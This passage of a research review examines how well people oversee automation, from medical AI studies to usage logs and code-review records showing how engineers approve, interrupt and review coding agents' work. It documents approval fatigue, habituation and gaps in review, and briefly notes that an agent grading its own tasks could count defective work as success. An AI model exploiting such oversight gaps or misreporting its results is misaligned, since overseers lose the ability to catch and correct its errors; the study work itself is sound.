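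Experience gave more protection in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 scans with and without AI. Of the scans on which the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. More skilled people also caught more silent defects in the programming experiments. Both results make it more important to know whether people who work with AI keep their skill.

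### Does working with AI make doctors worse without it?

Colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, offers a direct test because doctors perform it both with and without AI that marks possible growths. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such an AI but used it in only some examinations. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, 28.4% of the time in the three months before the AI arrived and 22.4% of the time in the three months after.

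That is a large drop, but the study compared different patients at different times and had no group of doctors who never used the AI, so anything else that changed could have contributed. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so doctors may have been busier. Overload and deskilling would both lower the detection rate, and the before-and-after comparison cannot separate them.

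A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
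|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it and made no significant difference to the experienced ones. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. The apparent gain among inexperienced doctors almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

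The Norwegian result makes a lasting loss as large as the Polish one look unlikely among experienced doctors, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth. The 95% confidence interval for their odds ratio, comparing after AI with before, ran from 0.76 to 1.12, where 1 means no change and the Polish drop corresponds to about 0.73. The evidence on inexperienced doctors is thinner, because three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed.

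Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear some time after people stop using AI. They also point to a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI arrived, a result that the commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls "a reassuring signal". Three years is long enough, though, for doctors to improve through ordinary practice, which could hide a loss.

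The Polish arrangement is the closer match for engineering, because firms are unlikely to withdraw coding agents. If an AI reviewer checks most changes and an engineer checks the rest alone, even a temporary drop in her attention would matter. But if the drop is temporary, firms could expect a period of unaided work to restore her performance, which would be much cheaper than training a new expert.

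### Mammography with fewer human readings

The strongest evidence that people can safely do less checking comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI first scored each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist then read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

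The table combines results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) with figures on cancers found and workload from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result, before the next screening or within two years.

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
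|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | – |

Radiologists thus did far less reading, and screening found more cancers without more false alarms. A human still read every mammogram, so review coverage stayed at 100%, but most women no longer got a second, independent reading.

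Interval cancers are the most important outcome because they include the cancers that screening missed. The rate was 12% lower with AI-supported screening, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could easily be chance. The result still met the trial's goal of showing that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse.

The rise in sensitivity needs to be interpreted more cautiously, because screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings. Some of the additional cancers might have been found at the next screening anyway, or might never have caused harm. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

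MASAI's rule resembles the ticket shop's policy of checking payment changes more closely than other changes. Such a policy works only if the AI can identify the risky cases. In the study of different AI versions, the older version gave the highest score to 87% of the cancers found at screening but to only 45% of the interval cancers. Under the MASAI rule, the cancers with lower scores would have had one human reader.

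Results from the standard procedure also help test the laboratory findings about rare targets. Fewer than seven in 1,000 women in that group had a cancer that screening or a later diagnosis revealed, and pairs of radiologists found 74% of these cancers. Some of the others may not have been visible at the time of screening. Players of the baggage-screening game found only 27% of the rarest items. Trained people who know what they are looking for, and whose programme checks their results, can evidently do much better.

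### How far the comparison with engineering goes

People who supervise coding agents, like those who supervise automation in these fields, have to notice the failures of a system that usually works. The table shows where the conditions differ.

| | Airline cockpit | Partly automated car | Breast screening | Code review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Seconds to minutes | Seconds | Enough to look again | Often hours or days |
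| Supervisor's qualification | Pilot's licence and regular tests | Ordinary driving licence | Medical licence | Usually no licence |
| How missed errors come to light | Investigation of crashes | Investigation of some crashes | Later cancer diagnoses | Complaints, outages or not at all |
| Can people undo the damage? | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes, with later treatment | Often for the code, less often for its effects |

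Code review allows more time than driving, so it is less vulnerable to the kind of failure behind the fatal crash in Tempe, where a few seconds of inattention were enough. That time helps less when the reviewer doesn't know what to look for. The programmers who missed silent defects were not under time pressure, and most of them made extra checks that could not have exposed the defect.

Licensing matters partly because it can force people to keep practising. US pilots may not fly under instrument rules after six months of inactivity, and Casner and colleagues trace such limits to research on how quickly different skills fade. A software engineer can usually keep approving payment code no matter how long ago she last wrote any. Casner's results suggest that a practice requirement for reviewers should focus on diagnosing unfamiliar faults, because typing code is probably closer to the hand-eye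 skills, which last.

The biggest advantage these fields have over software may be how they investigate failures. The NTSB publishes its findings, so other companies could read how Uber's safeguards had failed. It does not assign legal blame, and US law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. When a software change loses customers' tickets, the firm usually investigates itself and may publish nothing. Medical screening programmes go further than crash investigations by also counting errors that nobody noticed at the time. The closest software equivalent would be to follow a random sample of approved changes for two years and record every fault traced to them.

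Engineering has the advantage of reversibility, since a team can release a change to a few customers first and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Engineers who design bridges or aircraft have less of this advantage, because their mistakes are harder to undo once the design is built. For them, aviation's experience with irreversible failures may be the better guide, although pilots supervise a machine in operation while designers approve a plan.

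### Why oversight can weaken while safety improves

Suppose an automated system's failures would cause total harm *F*, and people prevent a share *s* of it. The remaining harm is *F*(1 − *s*). If people stop checking, the remaining harm rises to *F*. For the system to be as safe as before, the harm from its failures must fall by the share that people used to prevent.

So the better people are at catching an automated system's errors, the more the system has to improve before they can stop checking it. If reviewers caught 39% of silent defects, as programmers did in *Looks Fine to Me*, an agent that caused 39% less harm would make up for losing the reviewers. If, hypothetically, pilots catch 99% of an autopilot's dangerous failures, the autopilot would have to improve a hundredfold before an airline could fly without pilots. This explains how a field can become very safe with automation and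 still depend heavily on human supervisors.

The formula also shows when weaker oversight is dangerous. If the agent causes 39% less harm per change but the firm drops its reviewers, the two effects cancel and each change is as safe as before. If the firm then ships three times as many changes, total harm triples. The calculation treats all harm as interchangeable, but an agent might eliminate thousands of small faults and leave the rare, serious one that a human reviewer would have caught.

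It also matters whether the AI does the work or backs up the person doing it. Reagan and colleagues note that cars with systems that warn drivers or step in to avoid a crash have repeatedly had fewer crashes than cars without them. Those systems back up a person who is still driving, much as the MASAI software supported a radiologist who was still reading. With Pilot Assist, the car does the routine driving and the person becomes the backup. AI that checks an engineer's code for defects is likewise a backup, while an engineer who approves a coding agent's work is backing up the AI. The good results from mammography are therefore better evidence for using AI as an additional reviewer than for letting it write code with less human review. Besides missing defects, as a screening AI can miss cancers, a coding agent can create defects that the reviewer then has to find.

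## Usage logs: how much engineers let AI agents do unattended

Companies that sell coding agents can see from usage logs how often engineers approve each action, interrupt the agent or leave it running. These logs cover millions of real interactions, but they seldom show whether the agent made an error that the user should have caught.

### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code and how customers' own software uses Anthropic's models. It divides Claude Code sessions into turns. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it.

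Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without asking permission (full auto-approve) in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each action before it happens to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

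The experienced users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start, since they used Claude Code so heavily. The auto-approve figures include only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them on February 18, 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, and some people may simply have taken a while to change the setting.

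### Interruptions per turn and per action

The interruption rate per turn is hard to interpret because a turn can contain one action or a hundred. Experienced users interrupt 1.8 times as often per turn as beginners, but if their turns contain more than 1.8 times as many actions, they interrupt less often per action.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers a rough guide to the length of turns. It covers about 400,000 sessions, in which Claude rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions and an expert's to about 12, partly because experts take on different work. After the researchers adjusted for the kind and value of the task, the user's occupation and other factors, each of the four steps from novice to expert added only about 9% more actions, or 41% in total. The table combines both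 ratios with the interruption rates.

| | New users | Experienced users, if turns have 2.4 times as many actions | Experienced users, if turns have 1.4 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions per 100 turns | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Actions per 100 turns | 500 | 1,200 | about 700 |
| Interruptions per 1,000 actions | 10 | 7.5 | about 13 |

Interruptions per action could therefore have fallen by a quarter or risen by more than a quarter. Neither column is an estimate of the true rate, because understanding a task is different from having used Claude Code for months. But the calculation shows that the rise in interruptions per turn is not enough to determine whether experienced users supervise as much as before.

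A user who stops approving each action also gives up the chance to refuse it. If a turn has five permission prompts and she refuses 3% of such prompts, she has about a 14% chance of refusing at least one. Four more interruptions per 100 turns would not replace those refusals, although a well-timed interruption may matter more than several refusals of trivial commands. A fair comparison would therefore count both refusals and interruptions.

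Users also interrupt for reasons other than correcting an error. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. If the same shares apply to experienced users, those users interrupt to inform or correct the agent in only about 3% of turns.

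However, people do much of their correcting after the agent has stopped. SALT-NLP's *SWE-chat* (2026), a Stanford dataset of coding sessions from public software projects, records corrections, rejections or reports of failure in 45.7% of the Claude Code turns analysed. Including interruptions raises the share only to 50.2%. This supports Anthropic's view that approving each action is a poor measure of supervision. It does not show that experienced users object as often as new ones, and developers who work in public may be unusually attentive.

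Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same months, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better agent needs less help, so the drop in interventions could reflect justified trust. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and it could have counted work with a silent defect as a success. Interventions fell by 39%, so staff may have been catching a larger share of errors than before if errors halved, but probably a smaller share if errors fell by only a fifth.

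### Long turns and complex tasks

Most turns in Claude Code are too short for anyone to leave the agent alone for long. The median was about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The longest turns grew, with the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rising from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026 before declining somewhat. The rise was smooth, without a jump at each new model release, so Anthropic infers that better models were only part of the cause and that growing trust and more ambitious tasks also contributed.

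Outside data also show a few very long runs. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, from a company that sells tools for measuring engineering work, found a median Claude Code session of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. A human was active at most 30% of the time in 83% of the longest turns, compared with 9% of turns below the 90th percentile.

Part of that difference comes from turn length, since two minutes of attention is two-thirds of a three-minute turn but only about 2% of a 90-minute one. Jellyfish Research also found that some long-running agents were mostly waiting for automated builds and tests. An agent may therefore make few decisions in an hour without supervision.

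Complex work seems to get less human attention per action. Anthropic studied its customers' software and found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls (single actions such as running a command) on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. These figures are upper bounds, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes marked human involvement where there was none. Even when no one was involved in a call, someone may have checked the finished work, and only 0.8% of all calls appeared to be irreversible.

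The agent can partly make up for this by asking questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Asking helps only when the agent recognizes its own uncertainty. The ticket shop's agent did not register any ambiguity in its ten-minute rule, so it would not have asked. In SWE-chat's public projects, agents requested clarification in just 3.4% of turns.

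In the 400,000 sessions, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. This is some evidence that people shift their oversight towards goals as they delegate more. However, the percentages count every decision equally, so an engineer could make nine out of ten planning decisions and still leave the agent the one that causes customers' tickets to be lost.

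### What acceptance rates show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and it gives "approval fatigue" as a reason for automating these decisions. An approval rate alone can't show whether users review prompts carefully. Suppose a user sees 1,000 prompts, one of them dangerous, and refuses 69 harmless ones because she would prefer another approach. Her approval rate is 93.0% if she also refuses the dangerous one and 93.1% if she accepts it.

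Anthropic reported an even higher figure in August 2026. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. They may read plans more carefully, or they may have more to object to in a plan than in a command to list files. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that scrutiny also depends on trust, time pressure and the consequences of an action. They advise designers of permission systems not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference.

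In a more direct test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Habituation could explain this result, but so could other things. After fifty harmless prompts, testers had some reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. Testers who approve everything quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have included more careless people unless the researchers chose the moment at random. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Anthropic published the result to support auto mode, in which a second model replaces these prompts. Even so, the low catch rate early in a session suggests that many people approve commands without understanding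 them, whether or not they are habituated.

The acceptance rate also leaves out actions that no longer require approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Refusals appear to have dropped from 7% to 3%. If users mainly exempt commands they consider safe, refusals should have become more common, because the remaining prompts would be for riskier commands. Better agents or less careful users could explain the drop.

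Setting rules in advance is not necessarily safer than deciding on each action. In an experiment by Yan, cited by Salerno and colleagues, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules the participants wrote themselves blocked less of the agent's overreach than deciding whether to approve each action did.

Future auto-approve figures will be harder to interpret because auto mode is now the default for many Claude Code users, and in October 2026 Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. A session without human approval used to indicate that someone had changed a setting, but now it may only reflect the default.

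### Requests for a day's work

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's logs to study the size of the tasks people delegate to Codex, the company's coding agent. It covers personal users, client organizations and OpenAI's own staff. An AI model estimated how long each request would take an experienced human. The share of personal users who made at least one request estimated at more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. Over the same period, the share who made at least one request estimated at an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

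Part of the increase may come from people using Codex more often. If one request in 500 is that large, someone who makes ten requests a month has a 2% chance of making at least one of them, and someone who makes 150 has a 26% chance. For heavier use alone to explain the whole rise, each person would have to make roughly 15 times as many requests. People probably also began to ask for larger pieces of work.

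The eight-hour threshold is uncertain. Johnston and colleagues tested the model's estimates on 1,000 programming-contest problems and found a correlation of 0.65 with the times of the fastest human solvers. The estimates can therefore distinguish easy problems from hard ones, but contest problems are a weak test of whether they can identify a full day's engineering. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) therefore calls the estimates directional. They come from a random 0.1% of personal users who had allowed OpenAI to train on their data.

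When an agent completes a task that would take a person eight hours, the user receives a day's worth of decisions at once, though the agent may have worked unattended for much less time. The first prompt in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to request work that would take a person over an hour, which suggests that people hand over the largest part first and then refine it in smaller steps.

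### Several agents at once

An engineer who is waiting for one agent can start another. The table shows how much more common this is at OpenAI than elsewhere. Its last row covers one week in June 2026 and counts any overlap of more than 30 seconds between agents.

| | Personal accounts | Client organizations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users of ChatGPT or Codex who used Codex | under 1% | 17.3% | almost all |
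| Codex's share of the text that both products generated | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

At some point that week, 28.6% of OpenAI's staff ran five or more agents at the same time. This figure counts peaks, so someone who ran five agents for a minute counts the same as someone who did it every day. Total running time is a better measure of the load. The median employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours on June 11, which one person could follow quite closely. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours a day. Someone who spent eight hours only supervising those agents would have less than seven minutes for each hour they ran.

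Johnston and colleagues present OpenAI as an example of what agent use could become with few obstacles. Its staff know the technology well, receive training, and have no limits on how much they use it. Other firms may never reach the same level if they have confidential data, older software or stricter rules about who may change it. The gap between OpenAI and other firms suggests that a more capable model is not enough to make people delegate everything. Figures from AI companies' own staff, including the fall in interventions at Anthropic, are therefore a poor guide to how the average engineer works. The Next Web also points out that all the statistics in the Codex paper come from OpenAI, which profits from promoting the product.

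Running agents in parallel divides attention in several ways, most simply by leaving a person less time for each agent. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which coding agents generate text six to nine times as fast as an average adult reads. A person who read constantly could read about 11% to 16% of one agent's output, but only 4% to 5% of three agents' output. Agents often pause, and much of their output isn't worth reading, but the person still has to choose what to skip.

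Agents can also need help at the same time. If an engineer runs three agents and each independently needs her a fifth of the time, two or more will need her at once about 10% of the time. With five agents, that rises to 26%, and helping them would take up her whole day. Each time she returns to an agent, she also has to remember what she asked for and work out what it has done since.

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people at Microsoft Research who regularly run several agents at once, most commonly three. The interviewees missed agents that had stalled or were waiting for an answer, and lost track of which session was working on what. Their attention was divided much as it was in the flight simulations, except that the competing task was supervising another agent.

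Long and colleagues built a dashboard that shows which agents need attention and tested it with 16 developers on short coding tasks. With the dashboard, the developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and switched between contexts less, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The researchers did not plant defects, so it is unclear whether the dashboard changed the share of errors that developers caught.

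### Outside the recorded session

Most of these figures exclude the agents that people supervise least. Anthropic measured auto-approval, interruptions and expertise only in interactive sessions, where a user can respond. This leaves out agents that run from a script or on a schedule, which Anthropic says account for a substantial share of activity.

Rapid growth in the number of users can also hide changes in behaviour. Suppose half of all users are new and auto-approve 20% of their sessions, the other half are experienced and auto-approve 40%, and everyone has the same number of sessions. The average is then 30%. If the number of users doubles and all the additional users are new, the average falls to 25%, although nobody has become more cautious. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

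The logs usually end before code review begins. An engineer who auto-approves every command may read the whole pull request the next morning, or a colleague may read it for her. Another engineer may approve each command by hand and then merge the result unread. The second engineer would look more careful in the session logs, although someone is more likely to notice the missing tickets in the first case.

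SWE-chat matches each session with the code that the developer saved to the project, so its data is closer to the finished product. The share of sessions in which agents wrote at least 99% of the saved code rose from 18.3% in February 2026 to 52.6% by September 4. Newly added projects may account for some of the rise, because the dataset grew from about 200 projects to 707 between its April and September versions.

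SALT-NLP also ran an automated scanner for security flaws on the saved code. The scanner reported 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 added lines where agents had written nearly everything, compared with 0.12 where humans had written the code. Differences in project type could explain part of the gap. The scanner also finds only the flaws it has rules for, so it would not report a payment program that silently refuses a customer's second ticket.

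## Code review records: whether anyone looks and what they say

After an agent opens a pull request, the site that hosts the code records who commented on it, who approved it and when someone merged it. Researchers can study these records for millions of public changes, but the records don't show what anyone read. An engineer who thinks about the ticket shop's payment rule for an hour and approves it without comment leaves almost the same record as one who approves it in ten seconds.

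### More approvals and fewer comments

Yu and colleagues found that as 400 reviewers gained experience, they approved more of the changes submitted by AI agents. The 11,429 reviews span about seven months of 2025 and come from AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests on GitHub. The table orders the reviews by the reviewer's experience and compares the first tenth with the last tenth. Inline comments are attached to a particular line of code.

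| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Only commented | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Yu and colleagues interpret the fall in comments as a sign of declining effort, because it was concentrated among reviewers whose approval rates had risen. Those whose rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those with a stable rate wrote no fewer than before. But reviewers usually have less to say about a change when they approve it.

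They also tried to separate the effect of experience from that of time. If agents improved during 2025, approval should rise with the date for everyone, whereas if reviewers became habituated, it should rise with the number of reviews each person has done. Approval followed experience much more closely than the date. But the test is weak, because half of the reviewers had done 17 or fewer reviews, and each reviewer's experience increases along with the date.

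The comparison with human-written changes is more informative. In January 2025, reviewers in the same projects approved agents' changes in 30.7% of reviews and human-written ones in 37.8%. By June, they approved agents' changes about ten percentage points more often than human-written ones, so greater leniency towards everyone cannot fully explain the shift. But these are monthly averages that do not track individual reviewers, and the data are thin after June, with only 207 reviews of human-written changes in July.

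Part of the reversal came from a fall in approval of human-written changes, to 29.1% in June. Habituation to agents does not explain that fall. Developers may have started giving agents the easier tasks and keeping the harder ones. Approval would then rise for agents and fall for people even if reviewers were as strict as before. The median size of agents' changes stayed flat, which counts against this explanation, but size is only a rough measure of difficulty.

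The median time from opening a pull request to its review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Longer queues are a more likely cause than slower reading, and would be consistent with overloaded reviewers. But the time is measured from when the pull request opens, so it also includes any time spent on corrections before the review.

### Whether agents' code improved

Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality, so they could not rule out that the trust was justified. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) provide some evidence that such trust is justified. They compared 2,275 merged agent changes with 2,275 merged human ones in popular Python projects. To find bugs, they searched the projects' histories for corrections, using words such as "fix" and "crash", then traced the corrected lines back to the changes that introduced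 them.

They divided each project's period of agent use into four equal parts. Agents' changes introduced bugs less often than humans' changes in all four, although the difference was statistically significant only in the last. The rate for agents also fell significantly between the second part and the third. If agents' work had stayed the same while reviewers became careless, more bugs should have got through, so this result gives some support to the view that reviewers' trust was justified. However, there was less time to find bugs in later changes before data collection ended in November 2025, which could explain some of the fall.

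A study of follow-up fixes is less favourable to agents. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for pull requests that repaired a specific earlier change within 30 days of its merge. Human annotators checked a sample of the candidates and an AI model judged the rest. Over the same period, 3.68% of agents' changes had such a fix, compared with 2.34% of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

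Both results could be right, because the two studies count different things. The agent that made the faulty change also wrote the fix in 69.6% of cases. When a fix takes only one more prompt, a developer may open a separate pull request for a small fault that a human author would have corrected along with other work. Both methods also miss faults that nobody has noticed.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also examined whether changes that received more review needed fewer fixes. Across all projects, changes that later needed a fix had received slightly less review. But within a single project, a change with ten times as much recorded review activity as another had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. More discussion is therefore a sign of a troublesome change as well as a careful reviewer, and a fall in comments can mean that changes have become easier.

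### Wider coverage without a second person

People now review a larger share of agents' code changes. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, analysed pull requests from 2,860 public projects with changes by both agents and people. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged changes had no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the share for human-written changes, which had held steady at about 14%.

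Review looks worse in the average project. The next table shows who took part in reviewing merged changes, averaged across projects over the whole period. For an agent's change, the "author" is the developer who set the agent to work.

| People who took part in the review | Agents' changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One person other than the author | 4.6% | 18.7% |
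| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

These averages include the early months, when coverage of agents' changes was low. They also give every project equal weight, while the 12% gives every change equal weight. If one project merges 900 changes and leaves 5% unreviewed, and another merges 100 and leaves 60% unreviewed, then 10.5% of all the changes are unreviewed, but the average of the two projects' rates is 32.5%. Since the rate for human-written changes barely moved over time, the gap between 14% and 30.5% must come mainly from this weighting, because busy projects review a larger share of their changes than quiet ones do.

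Only about a quarter of agents' changes involved anyone beyond the author, compared with almost half of human-written ones. Review coverage can rise without increasing that share, because a change counts as reviewed even if only its author comments on it. If the ticket shop's engineer used to merge the agent's work without commenting and now comments on each pull request first, coverage rises from zero to 100%, even though nobody else has looked at her definition of a double charge. The share of agents' changes with no review fell much more sharply than the share of reviewed ones that involved only the author.

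Agarwal and colleagues point out that the comparison reverses if the agent counts as the author, because a review by the developer who prompted it then counts as independent. By that count, 65.5% of agents' changes have independent review, compared with 48.0% of human-written ones. This seems too generous, because the developer can judge the agent's code independently but not her own request.

Signs of scrutiny are also weaker for agents' changes. Half of them had no review comments, compared with 37.9% of human-written changes. Projects also merged agents' changes faster, although their median merge time rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to between two and three hours in early 2026.

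Projects that skipped review seem to have done so selectively. They merged 69% of agents' test changes without review, but only 25% of their bug fixes. This resembles the economic rule of checking where errors do the most harm. Skipping review of tests may be unwise, though, because a faulty test can let errors through in every later change.

If defects are equally common in reviewed and unreviewed changes, the share of all defects that reviewers catch equals coverage multiplied by the catch rate in reviewed changes. If coverage rises from 50% to 88%, the share caught falls only if that catch rate drops by more than 43%. The reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study wrote 22% fewer inline comments. If their catch rate had fallen by the same proportion, the rise in coverage would have more than made up for it. This calculation only illustrates how scrutiny could decline while oversight improves,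 because it combines two different samples and treats comments as a measure of defects caught.

Wider review coverage might produce a pattern that looks like habituation. When a project starts reviewing routine changes that it used to merge unread, the average reviewed change becomes simpler, so reviewers will approve more and comment less even if they are just as careful.

### What people write in reviews

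Much of the recorded review of agents' changes comes from other AI systems. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests from AIDev and found that 61.4% had no recorded review. Of the rest, AI alone reviewed 58.8%, people alone reviewed 10.1%, and both reviewed 31.1%. The paper's text gives the last share as 40.34%, but this appears to be a misprint of the count, 4,034, and the paper's table has the correct percentage.

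People took part in only 15.9% of all the agents' pull requests, so 84.1% had no recorded human review. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues mistakenly cite 61.4% as the share without human review.

This low figure partly reflects which projects use agents. In projects where both agents and people wrote pull requests, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones. Instructions to an AI agent made up 25.9% of human comments on agents' pull requests, compared with 1.6% of those on human-written ones.

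Duma and colleagues do not count these instructions as evaluation of the code. That is reasonable when someone tells an agent to fix a formatting error that an automated check already reported, but an engineer who tells the agent to compare order numbers instead of amounts has found a serious defect. The category for direct human review also includes comments such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me") and "thanks". The proportions therefore describe how people interact with agents better than how closely they read the code.

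Manual inspection also gives mixed results. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, examined 364 merged agent changes and found no sign in 79.1% of them that a reviewer had prompted revisions or corrected the code. Reviewers had done one or the other in 29 of 49 changes by Copilot but only 1 of 167 by OpenAI's Codex. Such a large gap probably has more to do with how people use the two agents than with how careful they are. For example, a developer may correct an agent in a private session before opening a pull request, and the review would not show those corrections.

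Other records suggest that reviewers sometimes give agents' work more attention. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. More rounds could mean closer scrutiny or worse code.

Some projects also hold agents to a stricter standard. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares agents' changes, almost all by an agent called Devin, with human changes in five projects. Among changes that no third party approved, 61% of the human ones were merged, usually by their own authors, compared with only 12% of the agents'. Projects merged about 95% of approved changes from each group. In one project, reviewers merged a person's proposal to delete some code, but the same proposal from an agent's account stalled.

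### Why the studies disagree

Estimates of the share of agent changes that get no human review range from 12% to 84%. The table shows how the estimates differ in period, sample and definitions.

| Source | Period | Changes counted | What counts as human review | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | Up to mid-2025 | All agent pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars | A recorded comment by a person | 84.1% |
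| Agarwal and colleagues, average project | May 2025 to February 2026 | Merged agent changes in projects with at least 10 stars | Any human review, including the author's | 34.5% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, all changes | February 2026 | As above | As above | About 12% |
| Amplifying's *Autonomy* | May to June 2026 | 230 merged agent changes in projects owned by organizations or with at least 10 stars | A human reviewer | 44.3% |

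Stars are a rough measure of a project's popularity on GitHub. The first row includes changes that nobody merged and counts silent approvals as no review, so it overstates how much unreviewed code enters projects. Its data also end at about the time Agarwal and colleagues found coverage starting to improve.

The last row is better compared with the average-project figure than with the 12%, so it does not show that coverage collapsed in the spring of 2026. Amplifying took each agent's changes from as many different projects as possible, which kept busy projects from dominating the sample. The sample has 230 changes, giving a margin of error of about six percentage points. Coverage ranged from 33% for Claude Code to 88% for Cursor, so the overall figure depends heavily on the mix of agents.

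*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counts a merged change as reviewed only if someone other than the author reviewed it within eight weeks. There is a gap in review rates between AI and other changes when every change counts equally, but no consistent gap when the results are weighted by contributor. A few prolific users of AI could therefore account for much of the gap.

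The study by Yu and colleagues follows people who already review agents' work often, from January to July 2025, and leaves out changes that nobody reviewed. Agarwal and colleagues count whether any person took part, mostly in later months. The two trends do not contradict each other, because the first study is evidence about how closely reviewers examine changes and the second about how often anyone takes part.

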